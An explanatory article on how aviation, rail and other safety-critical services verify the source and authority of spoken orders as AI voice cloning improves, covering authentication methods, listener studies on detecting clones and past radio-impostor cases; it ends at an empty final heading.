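# How safety-critical services confirm who is giving an order as AI voices improve

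## What has to be proved before a spoken instruction is obeyed?

Pilots, train drivers, ambulance crews and power-plant operators all take instructions by radio or telephone. Most of these channels carry no technical proof of who is speaking, so the people at either end rely on procedure and context, and often on recognising their colleagues' voices. Software can now produce a voice clone, synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person, which makes a familiar voice weaker evidence of who is speaking than it used to be.

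An airliner that has just landed may have to cross a second runway to reach its gate. The crew stops at the runway's edge until a controller in the tower radios a clearance to cross. Under *Taxi and Ground Movement Procedures*, issued by the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs air traffic control in the United States, the controller must specify where to cross and must normally clear one runway at a time. The crew then repeats the instruction, which is called a readback, so that the controller can correct any mistake. The *Manual on the Prevention of Runway Incursions*, from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air transport, requires pilots to read back every instruction to enter, cross or hold short of a runway and to include their call sign, while the controller listens for mistakes.

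Crews take readbacks seriously. *ORD Ground Control Procedures* (ASRS, 2026), a pilot's report to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, describes a controller at Chicago O'Hare who gave a crossing clearance and left no gap for a reply. The crew stayed where they were until they could read it back, which surprised the controller.

The US federal aviation rule *Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions* (eCFR) forbids anyone to fly against a controller's instruction in controlled airspace except in an emergency. A pilot who is uncertain about a clearance must ask at once.

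### Five separate questions

The crew at the runway's edge could ask whether the speaker is really a controller, whether that controller has the right to give this clearance now, whether the words arrived as spoken, whether the clearance is current, and whether the crew understood it. A check that settles one of these questions often provides no evidence about the others.

Authentication means establishing that a message comes from its claimed source or that a speaker is who they claim to be. People use the word loosely, and a glossary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than twenty definitions. Some concern the identity of a person or device, others the source of a message, and others whether the data is intact. The differences matter for a spoken order because an impostor can speak over a genuine radio, and an order from the right person can still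 arrive garbled.

Authority is the right, attached to a role, to give a particular instruction at a particular time, and a genuine controller can lack it. The FAA's *Airport Traffic Control* puts the "local" controller in charge of the active runways and requires the "ground" controller, who directs taxiing aircraft, to get the local controller's approval before letting anyone cross one. A ground controller who forgot to ask would still be genuine, but the clearance could put two aircraft on the same runway. The FAA also allows outsiders to speak on its radio channels when life or property is at stake, but its *Use of Communications* bars them from giving control instructions.

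The receiver needs proof that an instruction is new, a requirement that is easy to overlook. A recording of yesterday's clearance has the right voice and words, but obeying it could be fatal. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026), which covers air taxis and similar aircraft, lists the replay of genuine clearances as a threat, with duplicate or conflicting clearances as the symptom. The usual technical remedy is to include in each exchange something that cannot have existed earlier, such as the time or a number the receiver has just chosen.

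Readback tests whether the crew understood an instruction. The FAA's *Pilot Controller Roles and Responsibilities* makes the controller responsible for correcting a readback that is wrong, distorted or incomplete, so the procedure also catches words that the radio garbled. It does not test identity, since an impostor can listen to a readback and confirm it just as a controller would. It may still help expose an impostor on a shared channel, where the real controller might hear a crew repeat an instruction that nobody in the tower gave.

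### Codes, keys and certificates

In a challenge and response, one side asks for something that only a legitimate party can supply. A fixed password is a poor choice on an open radio channel because anyone who hears it can reuse it. A changing code is better, and is commonly made from a shared key, which is a secret number stored at both ends. Each end combines the key with the current time or a counter to produce the same short code, so the key is never transmitted. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for people logging in to US government services, allow codes as short as six digits. They require clock-based codes to change at least every two minutes and the checking side to accept each code only once.

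Anyone who can check a code made with a shared key can also produce one. If a whole fleet holds the same key, a correct code shows only that somebody in the fleet sent it, and one lost device compromises the key for everyone.

Digital signatures avoid this by splitting the key in two. The sender keeps a private key, which makes the signature, and publishes a matching public key, which can only check it. A thousand aircraft could verify a tower's signature without being able to forge it. The receivers still need to know that the public key belongs to the tower. They can check this with a certificate, which is a statement linking a public key to a named holder, signed by a body that everyone trusts. The same body has to be able to revoke the certificate if the private key leaks.

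Bretheim worked through an early version of this problem in *Cryptographic Authentication of Navigation Protocols*, for the radio beacons that aircraft steer by. Each beacon would sign its identity and position together with the time, so that aircraft could discard old signals. Bretheim also assumed a system of certificates and revocation. Much of the practical difficulty is in maintaining that system, because somebody must issue, renew and cancel the certificates for as long as the service runs.

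Engineers use cryptography at two levels. Device authentication proves that a registered radio, telephone or terminal is taking part. Message authentication proves that a particular message came from a key holder and that nobody altered it. Other checks need no cryptography in the conversation itself. In a call-back, the receiver ends the call and rings the claimed sender on a number already known to be theirs. Speaker verification software compares the speaker's voice with a stored sample from the person they claim to be, and synthetic speech detection software assesses whether a person or a machine produced the speech.

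| Check | What it proves | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Readback | The receiver heard the instruction correctly | Who gave it, and with what authority |
| Call-back | Someone on the known line confirms the order | Whether that person holds authority, and whether the line is still secure |
| Challenge and response | The speaker has the current code | Who is using the code, and whether the order is proper |
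| Device authentication | A registered device is taking part | Who is using it |
| Message authentication | A key holder sent this exact message; with a time or counter, that it is fresh | Whether the rightful person was using the key, and whether they had authority |
| Speaker verification | The voice resembles the stored sample | Whether the speech is live and human, and whether the speaker has authority |
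| Synthetic speech detection | The speech probably came from a person, or probably did not | Which person, and with what authority |

The standard example of the gap between device and user is a thief with a police officer's registered radio. The radio still passes device authentication, and if it signs everything sent through it, the thief's words pass message authentication too. NIST requires a way to cancel a device as soon as its owner reports it lost or stolen, but this helps only after somebody notices it is missing. Requiring a PIN or fingerprint at each use would narrow the gap further, but it would add a delay of seconds that a firefighter in gloves may not want.

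No check in the table establishes authority on its own. A certificate could name a role as well as a device, but roles move between people much faster than certificates normally do. US offshore oil and gas rules in the eCFR require everyone on a platform to know at all times who has ultimate work authority, including when it passes to somebody else. Operators of the other services face the same problem at every change of shift.

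### Why the channels stayed open

The channels are open partly because of their age. Civil aviation took over its radio technology from the military, and designers assumed that only a state could afford to interfere with it. *On Perception and Reality in Wireless Air Traffic Communications Security* (Strohmeier, Schäfer and colleagues, 2016) puts the typical development cycle for aviation systems at 20 to 30 years. It also reports a survey of 242 aviation professionals and private pilots, in which between 30% and 40% of those who used voice radio wrongly believed that it had technical checks of integrity and authenticity. The respondents were volunteers and are not presented as representative of the industry, but the belief was clearly not rare.

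Age is only part of the explanation. Openness is also useful, because many people need to hear the same transmission at once. A controller who suspects a false voice on the frequency, for instance, warns every aircraft in a single broadcast, and a security scheme must not leave some of them unable to hear it. Strangers sometimes need to join in too, such as a foreign aircraft with a failing engine or a fire crew from the next county. Any system of keys must either reach all of these people in advance or include a bypass for emergencies. The OPC Foundation's *Authentication in the OT-Environment* lists emergency access to equipment among the needs of industrial automation, and notes that the most limited field devices currently have no certificate system.

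When Strohmeier and colleagues wrote, aviation had voice authentication procedures, but only for military flights and only if the pilot insisted. Civil controllers did not use them because they took too long and used up too much of the radio channel.

The most serious objection is that a check can refuse genuine orders. Any check that relies on measurement will sometimes let an impostor through (false acceptance) and sometimes turn away the real person (false rejection). A stricter threshold lowers false acceptance but raises false rejection. NIST requires biometric systems, which recognise people by physical or behavioural traits, to accept no more than one impostor in 10,000, and recommends that they reject fewer than 5% of genuine users. Somebody locked out of a tax account can try again or use another method. At a 5% rejection rate, a filter on an air traffic control frequency would block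 50 of every 1,000 genuine instructions, and one of those might be the order to turn away from another aircraft.

Cryptographic checks do not depend on a threshold, but they can still reject a legitimate sender because a certificate has expired, a clock has drifted or nobody has loaded a visiting crew's keys. This trade-off between security and availability is why NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), which covers industrial control systems, treats performance, reliability and safety as requirements that security has to accommodate. The conflict is smaller if a failed check triggers a warning but leaves the speech audible. The receiver then has to decide how to respond, and the right response depends on the kind of order.

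### Orders to stop and orders to proceed

Railways had rules for this long before digital radio. Under Transport Canada's *Signals*, any object that anyone waves violently on or near the track is a signal to stop. So is a hand signal whose meaning is unclear. But once a flagman has stopped a train, it must wait until that flagman tells it to proceed.

The offshore rules follow the same pattern. Any worker on a platform may order a stop to work that puts people or the environment in imminent danger, and whoever receives the order must comply immediately. Only the person with ultimate work authority may decide that the danger has passed and let work resume.

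When stopping is safe, it makes sense to ask for almost no proof of an order to stop, because obeying a false one causes delay, while ignoring a true one can kill people. An order to proceed needs more proof because the risks are reversed. In August 2023, unauthorised radio signals halted 25 passenger trains in four Polish provinces. TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms* quotes the railway's spokesman as saying that passengers were in no danger and that the average delay was seven minutes. The false stop orders were a nuisance and a matter for the police, but a false order to enter an occupied section of track could have been far worse.

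The rule has limits. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, and a pilot told to "climb" or "turn left" has no obviously safe alternative while checking the order. Stopping a train in a burning tunnel is more dangerous than letting it keep going. Even offshore, the person in charge must stop the work in an orderly and safe way. Repeated false stops could also teach staff to doubt real ones. The distinction works best for people who are already in a safe state, like the Chicago crew, who lost only a little time by waiting at the runway's edge. Services still have a reason to use their strongest checks on orders to proceed.

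### What a copied voice changes

Staff on open channels have never had proof of a speaker's identity, only clues such as a familiar voice. SKYbrary's *Unauthorised Use of ATC Frequency*, an entry in an aviation safety reference, treats a new voice alone as unremarkable, because controllers often hand over after an hour or two. But a new voice giving an illogical instruction should make the pilot suspicious enough to ask for confirmation. Strohmeier and colleagues wrote that people on the frequency quickly notice an intruder because the signal or voice changes. They considered intruders harder to detect in text messages, which lack that clue.

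Voice cloning removes this informal evidence, or at least makes it unsafe to rely on. According to the 2026 survey of air-mobility security, a cloned controller would give realistic instructions that fit with earlier exchanges, leaving the pilot little to notice. In its own field, NIST points out that biometric traits are not secrets, since others can often obtain them without consent, and rules that "biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used". *When Voice Is No Longer Proof* (Shearman, 2026), which is mainly about banks and public services, adds that people can hardly revoke a copied voice. Neither NIST nor Shearman deals with control rooms or cockpits, but controllers talk on an open frequency all day, so the point about secrecy applies at least as strongly to them.

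An impostor with a cloned voice still has to reach the listener, and how hard that is varies greatly between services. Civil aviation's voice frequencies have no protection, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can technically speak on them. On a network with device authentication, the impostor needs a registered device as well as the cloned voice. A cloned voice also does not provide the current code in a challenge and response, or enable the impostor to answer when the receiver rings back on a known line.

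## How well can synthetic speech pass for a real operator?

Synthetic speech can sound human without sounding like anyone in particular. Advertisers and audiobook publishers use these generic voices, which software produces from written text. Voice cloning software also starts from text, but combines it with a numerical description of one person's voice, derived from a recording. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) distinguishes both from voice conversion, in which somebody speaks and software makes them sound like another person.

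An imitation has to be better when the listener knows the real speaker's voice. A pilot arriving from abroad has probably never heard the controller before, so any voice that sounds human and professional may be convincing, including an impostor's own. A plant operator who talks to the same shift supervisor every day expects a particular voice, and only a good clone would match it.

A convincing recording is easier to produce than a convincing conversation, because its maker can listen to the result and try again. In January 2024, a robocall imitating President Biden's voice told Democratic voters not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The call, described in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), lasted 40 seconds, and its makers did not have to answer any questions.

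In a live exchange, the software has to respond to what the other person has just said within the normal pause between speakers, and it cannot take back a mispronounced word. A clone that works from text also has to wait for a person or another program to write the reply. Voice conversion avoids that wait because the impostor speaks the reply, but the software must convert each sound before the impostor has finished the sentence. Sun and colleagues add that voice conversion does not reliably reproduce the target's accent, so the impostor's own accent may be audible.

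These obstacles are getting smaller. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) mentions Daisy, a talking AI agent that the telephone company O2 released to waste scammers' time. A synthetic voice could therefore already hold a live conversation if it did not have to match a real person. In December 2025 the deepfake researcher Siwei Lyu forecast in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake* that synthetic performers would begin reacting to people in real time in 2026. This was an expert's expectation, and he did not report a test. The listening experiments below all used recordings, so they measure how a clone sounds but not how well it can answer an unexpected question.

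### What listeners notice

Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 people living in the United States and played clips, about five seconds on average, to 604 listeners. In one experiment, 304 of them heard two clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some voices were artificial. When the clips paired a real person with their clone, listeners answered "same" about 80% of the time. The typical listener gave that answer for only 11% of pairs from two real people with similar voices, so listeners were not simply answering "same" to everything.

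The other 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, but they also mistook about a third of the real voices for AI.

Lavan and colleagues found that voice clones were harder to detect than generic synthetic voices. They used recordings of 40 real speakers, a clone of each, and 40 generic synthetic voices matched to the speakers by gender and accent. Three groups of 50 listeners heard the real voices mixed with the generic voices, the clones, or both. Listeners called the generic voices human about 40% of the time, but they called the clones human almost as often as the real voices.

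The team also calculated a score called d-prime, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general tendency to answer "human":

d′ = z(share of real voices called human) − z(share of synthetic voices called human)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of zero means listeners cannot tell real and synthetic voices apart. The average listener scored 1.30 when comparing real voices with generic ones, but only 0.10 with clones. In the experiment that mixed all three types, the score for clones was 0.13. The same formula gives roughly 0.7 for the average results from Barrington and colleagues, which is still poor but well above zero.

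Differences in how the clips were prepared may explain much of this gap. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths and background noise from both real and cloned speech, and regenerated clones that had audible faults. Barrington and colleagues cleaned their clips less. All their listeners correctly classified six of the recordings, all of real people, with audible mouth clicks and plenty of "um" and "ah". Cleaning removes clues like these. An impostor can't remove them from a real operator's speech on a live call, although a well-drilled operator reading out a standard instruction may not hesitate much either.

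*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), the most recent large study, collected 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners, who compared recordings of 100 public figures with other real recordings, clones and blends of two voices. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording to be the same speaker in 59% of responses, compared with only 69% for two real recordings of the same person from different occasions. The figure was 91% for two parts of a single recording, which suggests that much of the disagreement comes from people sounding different from one day or microphone to the next. Barrington and colleagues, whose clones were matched to the real speaker 80% of the time, recorded all their speakers through the same web application, which probably made matching easier.

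| Study | Question | Answer for clones | Answer for real voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, 304 listeners | Same person? | "Same": 83% (median listener) | "Same": 100% (median listener) |
| Barrington and colleagues, 300 listeners | Real or AI? | "Real": 39% | "Real": 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, 50 listeners, clones and real voices | Human or AI? | "Human": 58% | "Human": 62% |
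| Lavan and colleagues, 50 listeners, all three types | Human or AI? | "Human": 70% | "Human": 72% |
| Tang and Groh, 1,290 listeners | Same person? | "Same": 59% | "Same": 69% |

Lyu's statement that voice cloning had crossed an "indistinguishable threshold" fairly describes how human the clones in the Lavan experiments sounded. It is less accurate for identity, because listeners still accept a clone as a particular person somewhat less often than they accept the person. Clones also vary widely. In the Tang and Groh study, some clones were accepted by every listener and others by none, so a safety service should not assume that it would face an average clone.

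Older experiments gave more reassuring results, but they are now outdated. Sun and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in English and Mandarin in which listeners spotted about 73% of fakes, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. Barrington and colleagues cite a 2022 study with about 80% accuracy, and note that neither experiment used the best commercial cloning of its day. Hany Farid, a co-author of the Barrington study, told UC Berkeley that in early 2022 he had advised his students not to worry about fake audio, and that he was proved wrong within months.

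### What carries over to a control room

All three teams recruited their listeners through online platforms, and the listeners' only task was to judge voices. A controller or dispatcher hears short standard phrases over a radio or telephone, often in noise and while doing something else. Researchers have tested some of these differences, but others are only presumed to matter.

The best evidence concerns short, standard phrases. Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately. In a small follow-up with 30 new listeners, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, so the team could not fully separate the effects of length and scripting. An operational order is usually both short and close to scripted, so it should be harder to judge whichever factor matters. However, none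 of these studies tested actual radio phraseology.

Barrington and colleagues suggest drawing a suspicious speaker into a longer conversation with open-ended questions. This is practical on a telephone line between two control rooms, but much less so on a busy air traffic frequency, where other crews are waiting to speak. Bakkouche, McGhee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Human Voice in AI*, note that clones often struggle to copy the way a speaker's pitch moves. Standard phrases may hide this weakness, because a short clearance gives a listener little pitch movement to judge.

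The evidence on noise is partial. Many listeners in the Barrington study named background noise as a clue, but the amount of noise had no significant effect on their accuracy, and the study advises people to ignore it. The noise was in volunteers' own recordings, however, and differs from radio static or an alarm in a control room. PsyPost's *AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments* describes an experiment in which people understood clones better than real voices when there was noise. The experiment did not test whether people could detect the clones, but it gives no reason to expect noise to make a false order harder to follow than a real one.

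The effect of narrow bandwidth is only presumed. The clips that Lavan and colleagues used could carry frequencies up to about 11 kHz, roughly three times the limit of a traditional telephone line, and neither they nor Barrington and colleagues simulated a radio or telephone channel. Removing the higher frequencies might hide a clone's faults, but it would also remove some of the detail people use to recognise a colleague. Lyu thinks fakes fool people especially easily on low-resolution video calls, which suggests that a poor channel helps the impostor, but a proper test on radio-quality speech would be useful because his observation is about video.

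These experiments did not directly test the effect of workload either. Barrington and colleagues note that their listeners gave the voices their full attention, and that people in real situations may pay less attention and be easier to fool. This seems very plausible for a controller handling a dozen aircraft, but the size of the effect is unknown.

Clones are also likely to be rare on an operational channel, whereas they made up half of the clips in the Barrington real-or-AI test. If one order in 10,000 came from a clone, an operator who judged voices as the test's listeners did would have a 61% chance of noticing it, but would also doubt roughly 3,260 genuine orders, which is too many for any service to work. In practice, people who almost never heard a clone would become less suspicious, so they would raise fewer false alarms but also be less likely to catch a clone.

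Suspicion also depends on what people have recently heard. Listeners in the Lavan experiments called the same recordings of 40 real voices human 81% of the time when the other voices were generic synthetic ones, but only 62% of the time when the other voices were clones. Training staff to listen for clones could therefore make them doubt their real colleagues.

Operators are probably better at detecting clones of voices they know. Tang and Groh cite earlier research showing that people are considerably less accurate at matching unfamiliar voices than at recognising familiar ones, and listeners in their own study did not correctly name the speaker in 78% of judgements. A plant operator who has worked with a supervisor for years may well notice faults that these listeners missed. Accent could be one clue, since the most successful listeners in the Barrington identity experiment mentioned it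 more often than the least successful. Some voices are also harder to copy. The Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* describes a test with 12 speakers in which cloning worked well for healthy voices but less well for rough, strained or breathy ones. None of these studies tested operators on clones of their own colleagues, which is the experiment control rooms most need.

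### The Rubio messages

In mid-June 2025 somebody opened an account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov. *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* (CBS News) quotes the US State Department's warning to its embassies. The impostor used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers. At least two of the five received voicemails. The department thought the likely aim was to gain access to information or accounts. *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* (Lee, 2025) quotes an official who called the hoaxes unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated".

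Before this case, the FBI had warned about AI-generated voice messages from people posing as senior US officials, and CyberScoop reports that the bureau later traced such activity back to 2023. Lee also describes someone who impersonated Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Some people who answered the calls heard a voice like hers, which may have been AI-generated, but the calls did not come from her number.

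The Rubio messages show that someone could, without much sophistication, put an imitation of a very senior official in front of other senior officials. They are weak evidence about operational channels, because the impostor needed only a public messaging app, not access to a closed network. A voicemail also does not have to answer questions or fit what a train or aircraft is doing at that moment. However, a pilot told to turn immediately cannot wait an hour and ask an aide to check, as a minister can. The Wiles calls are closer to a live exchange, but it is uncertain whether they used AI.

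### The cockpit recording

UPS flight 2976 crashed shortly after take-off from Louisville, Kentucky, in 2025, killing 15 people, including all three pilots. US law forbids the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates such accidents, from releasing cockpit audio. But its investigators published spectrograms (pictures of the frequencies in a sound) while trying to identify an unexplained ringing on the recording.

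In May 2026 members of the public turned the pictures back into sound. In *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026), Michigan Public interviewed one of them, who had no background in audio and needed about ten minutes with AI coding tools. He said the AI was only using existing methods, which somebody could have applied by hand more slowly. According to KRDO, one clip that circulated covered the last 30 seconds of the flight, with background noise and echoes. The NTSB's *Docket Status* describes such results as "approximations" of the recording. The board temporarily closed its public files on all investigations, and 41 were still under review at the end of May.

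The software in this case recovered an approximation of words the pilots had really spoken. It did not generate new statements in their voices, and no live channel was involved, although people sometimes mention the case alongside voice cloning. OECD's *AI Reconstructs and Leaks Protected Cockpit Audio from UPS Crash* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also treats the incident as the reconstruction of audio from an image.

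The case is relevant to cloning mainly because it shows how a recording of operational staff can leak from material its publisher did not think of as audio. Lyu says a few seconds of speech are enough for a convincing clone. Such leaks may matter more to signallers and plant operators than to air traffic controllers, whose voices are already public.

### Has a cloned voice given an operational order?

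As of early December 2026, no confirmed case of a cloned voice giving orders on an aviation safety channel appears to be public. This is less certain for railways, dispatch radio and industrial plants.

Sun and colleagues report that in 2019 a UK energy company lost $243,000 after a cloned voice impersonated the chief executive of its parent company. The company acted on a false instruction from a familiar-sounding superior, but the instruction was to pay money, not to operate equipment. *AI hoaxes are deceiving 911 dispatchers* (Diaz, 2026) describes hoax emergency calls in which synthetic voices pose as members of the public. *About aircraft communications, geopositioning, and AI privacy* (Sandvik, 2026) mentions a 2025 conference talk that warned how AI could impersonate controllers but did not report an attack.

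In September 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, said that hackers could transmit fraudulent cancellations of clearances to aircraft. Reuters' *US report says FAA must better address threats to aircraft communication* (2026) reports that this could cause delays or safety problems, but not that it has happened. The auditors also found that the FAA cannot detect every kind of threat to its radio spectrum in real time. This makes the lack of confirmed cases less reassuring, especially since investigators could mistake an order from a convincing voice clone for a controller's error.

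## How do pilots know that a voice on the radio is a controller?

Suppose an airliner is approaching its destination and the controller wants it to descend to 6,000 feet. Each controller manages a sector, or block of airspace, and every crew in the sector listens on the same radio frequency. The previous controller told this crew to switch to that frequency, and they announced themselves when they did. The new controller answered, which gave them some reason to think they had reached the right person.

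The controller starts with the aircraft's call sign, usually the airline's radio name and a flight number, then gives the order in standard words, such as "descend to six thousand feet". The crew read the order back and add their call sign. If the pilot says "five thousand", the controller says "negative", repeats the correct altitude and listens for a second readback.

No step in this exchange authenticates the speaker. Aviation authorities publish the frequencies and standard phrases, and anyone listening can learn the call signs. A call sign identifies the aircraft, while the person on the ground gives only the name of a control unit. An impostor can also correct a readback. Technical additions to the radio could provide some proof of who is speaking, but the basic system is very old. The first air-to-ground radio dates from 1917, and Dassonville (2022) writes in *Improving Pilot-Controller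 Communication Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence* that the technology has remained largely unchanged since aviation's early days.

### How a false order comes to light

Pilots depend on people and equipment outside the conversation to expose a false order. The real controller is usually the quickest check, since he or she listens to the same frequency and can cancel it. Other crews may also notice the order, particularly if it sends an aircraft towards them.

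A controller cannot warn pilots about an impostor the controller cannot hear. SKYbrary lists reception by only the pilot or only the controller as a typical sign of a false transmission. Aircraft radio needs a fairly clear path between antennas, so a crew in the air can pick up signals that never reach the tower. In September 2016, a crew approaching Melbourne reported two instructions that the tower controller had neither given nor heard, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report *Unlawful communications, Melbourne area, Victoria, September to November 2016*.

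A genuine correction can also get lost. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. About two minutes earlier, the controller had told the helicopter crew that a jet was "circling" to a different runway. According to an account published by the Senate Commerce Committee, the crew missed that word because of poor radio reception.

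A pilot who doubts an order can ask the controller to confirm it. SKYbrary notes that impostors usually do not repeat their instructions when challenged, and advises pilots who get no answer to report the suspicious call. A controller who warns all crews about an impostor should also tell them to ask for confirmation before complying. This resembles a challenge and response, but it requires no secret, so a bolder impostor could say yes. The main benefit is that the real controller gets a second chance to notice the false order.

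Radar gives controllers evidence that does not depend on what anyone says. In one of the Melbourne incidents, a man pretended to be the pilot of a light aircraft in distress. The court heard that the controller became suspicious because radar showed no aircraft at the position he gave, according to The New Daily's *Melbourne Airport hoax caller spared jail for fake transmissions to passenger planes* (2019). Radar is less useful against a false order to a real aircraft, because the controller sees a deviation only after it has begun. There is no radar coverage over oceans and some remote regions.

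Crews also compare each order with the route they expect to fly. At Jorge Newbery Airport in Buenos Aires, a pilot noticed that a take-off clearance contained the wrong data and told the real controller, who called the police. The Points Guy reports that police caught a 60-year-old man near the airport. This check works best in cruise, when plans rarely change. Close to a busy airport, controllers change headings, altitudes and even runways at short notice, so an unexpected order is usually genuine.

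On the ground, pilots can check a radio clearance against lights. A stop bar is a row of red lights across the taxiway at the runway's edge, which the controller switches off when clearing an aircraft to cross. Under international guidance, pilots should not cross a lit stop bar even if they have heard a clearance. Some airports also have runway status lights, which turn red automatically when sensors detect conflicting traffic. An impostor with only a radio controls neither system. But many airports have no such lights, and some use their stop bars only in poor visibility. Unlit status lights also don't mean that a pilot has permission to cross, so they cannot confirm that a clearance is genuine.

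In the air, the last safeguard is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Equipment on each airliner exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and estimates whether they are on course to collide. It first issues a traffic advisory, which tells the crew to look for another aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, which tells them to climb or descend. Pilots follow a resolution advisory even when a controller has told them to do the opposite. TCAS therefore protects against a dangerous order whether it comes from an impostor or a controller who has made a mistake. It does not protect an aircraft from flying into a mountain, and it gives no resolution advisories very close to the ground.

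### Impostors before voice cloning

For six weeks in 1993, a man who called himself the "Roanoke Phantom" gave false orders to pilots at Roanoke Regional Airport in Virginia. He told them to break off landings, change altitude or switch frequency. An FBI agent testified that his calls were easy to recognise as fakes at first, but that he learned the right terminology and became very convincing (Stowe, 1994, *Air-Traffic 'Phantom' Gets 8 Years*). He learned the terminology by listening to real controllers, and there is no suggestion that he sounded like any particular one.

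The real controllers always managed to correct him, according to the Roanoke Times' *Federal Appeals Court Upholds 'Roanoke Phantom' Sentence* (1995), and nobody crashed. But according to a federal affidavit, one of his orders would have sent an aircraft into the surrounding mountains if the crew had followed it. Stowe gives his sentence as eight years and four months, while the report of his failed appeal gives it as 10 years and four months. Both are far longer than the roughly two years that sentencing guidelines had suggested, because the judge found that he had intentionally endangered aircraft.

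The Melbourne case is better documented. On 25 October 2016 a former baggage handler, then 19, impersonated the tower controller three times. He ordered one crew to abort their take-off, although they were coming in to land. The real controller heard all three calls and immediately told the crews what to do.

Two days later he told the crew of a Boeing 737 to "go around", which means to abandon the landing and climb away. The aircraft was about 200 feet above the ground. The crew could see no reason for the order, but decided that questioning it at that height might cause more confusion, and obeyed. As they began to climb, the controller told them the order was false and they could still land. They continued the climb and landed safely on the next approach.

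Accounts differ on how dangerous this was. The ATSB concluded that the series of false calls had minimal impact on aircraft. The New Daily reports evidence in court that the 737 came within 1.8 nautical miles of an aircraft preparing to take off, when the safe minimum was 3. The prosecutor said the two flights' similar call signs added to the confusion. A go-around is a routine manoeuvre and normally the cautious choice, so the crew's decision was reasonable. The shared frequency helps little when a crew has only a second or two to act. The controller heard the impostor and corrected him, but the aircraft was already climbing.

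Melbourne's controllers had no local instructions for dealing with an impostor, so they improvised. Within three minutes of the go-around, they had added a warning to the recorded information that arriving crews listen to. They also prepared to confirm clearances with light signals from the tower, a method meant for aircraft whose radios have failed. A radio impostor cannot fake these signals, but they can convey only a few simple orders, and the crew must be able to see them. Shift managers also played recordings of the impostor so that controllers would know his voice. This was sensible in 2016, but it would not help against someone using a clone of a colleague's voice.

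Airservices Australia, which runs the country's civil air traffic control, defended the lack of detailed instructions. It told the ATSB that controllers will always assume a broadcast is real, and that a formal hoax procedure might make them doubt genuine calls. In the same series, controllers treated the first false distress call on 27 October as a real emergency for 33 minutes, until the maritime rescue authority found that it was a hoax. They resolved the next in three minutes because the caller had used a real aircraft's registration, so they could check with its crew. The delays were a nuisance, but ignoring a genuine distress call could have led to deaths.

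*Teen charged with fake air traffic control calls* (Creedy, 2016) reports that the impostor faced up to 20 years in prison. He pleaded guilty to three charges, including endangering aircraft and passengers, and received a two-year sentence that the court effectively suspended on conditions such as mental health treatment.

In January 2021 German police arrested a 32-year-old man in Berlin for allegedly giving false flight orders while posing as an aviation official. Over six months he had contacted the pilots of passenger, transport and police aircraft, according to ARY News' *Man impersonates aviation officer, directs air traffic using radio* (2021). Gulf News' *Berlin man caught directing flight traffic with radio* reports that police identified his apartment after sending a helicopter to the neighbourhood in the hope that he would call it, which he did. Locating a transmitter with direction-finding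 equipment is relatively easy, according to SKYbrary, but the Roanoke, Melbourne and Berlin impostors were each active for between six weeks and six months. Tracing a caller supports a prosecution and stops later calls, but it does little for the crew who receive the first one.

These three men had no connection with air traffic control, but the false orders over the Horn of Africa in 2024 probably came from people who did. In February 2024, Somaliland, which broke away from Somalia in 1991 without international recognition, claimed control of its own airspace. AIN's *Weaponized Air Traffic Controller Calls Threaten African Air Safety* (2024) describes the area as one of the main routes into Africa from the Middle East and Asia. Within days of the claim, OPSGROUP, a network through which flight crews and operators share information about risks, had at least ten reports of a "fake controller"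 telling aircraft to climb or descend.

OPSGROUP's *New RISK WARNING* (2025) says the speakers were probably genuine controllers working outside their jurisdiction, who appeared to be imitating the recognised centre in Mogadishu. They had the skills and perhaps the job title of a controller, but no authority over those aircraft. The crews needed to know which centre the speaker worked for and whether that centre was in charge, so proof that the speaker was a trained controller would not have been enough.

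Crews on two El Al flights received orders that did not match their planned route. According to allAfrica, a crew disobeyed, switched to another means of communication and checked with other controllers. A former head of Israel's Civil Aviation Authority told the newspaper Maariv, in remarks that The Jerusalem Post published, that the speaker's manner had apparently made the pilots suspicious. El Al said in a statement quoted by JNS that this was not a security incident and that nobody had singled out its aircraft, although some press accounts speculated about a hijacking. The airline had warned its pilots beforehand, so the incident is weaker evidence of how crews respond when they don't expect false orders.

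TCAS intervened in one case arising from the same dispute. Horn Diplomat's *Hostile Territory* reports that controllers in Mogadishu, the recognised centre, wrongly told a Qatar Airways crew to climb into conflict with an Ethiopian Airlines jet, and that a collision was narrowly avoided. WardheerNews' *Ethiopian And Qatar TCAS Advisory Shines Light On Somalian ATC Issues* quotes a less alarming account, in which the aircraft were flying to one side of their route and so had some horizontal separation. Somalia's aviation authority issued instructions for crews who hear conflicting orders, but the dispute has no legal outcome to report. In November 2025 OPSGROUP was still warning crews about unauthorised clearances.

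### Would a cloned voice make a difference?

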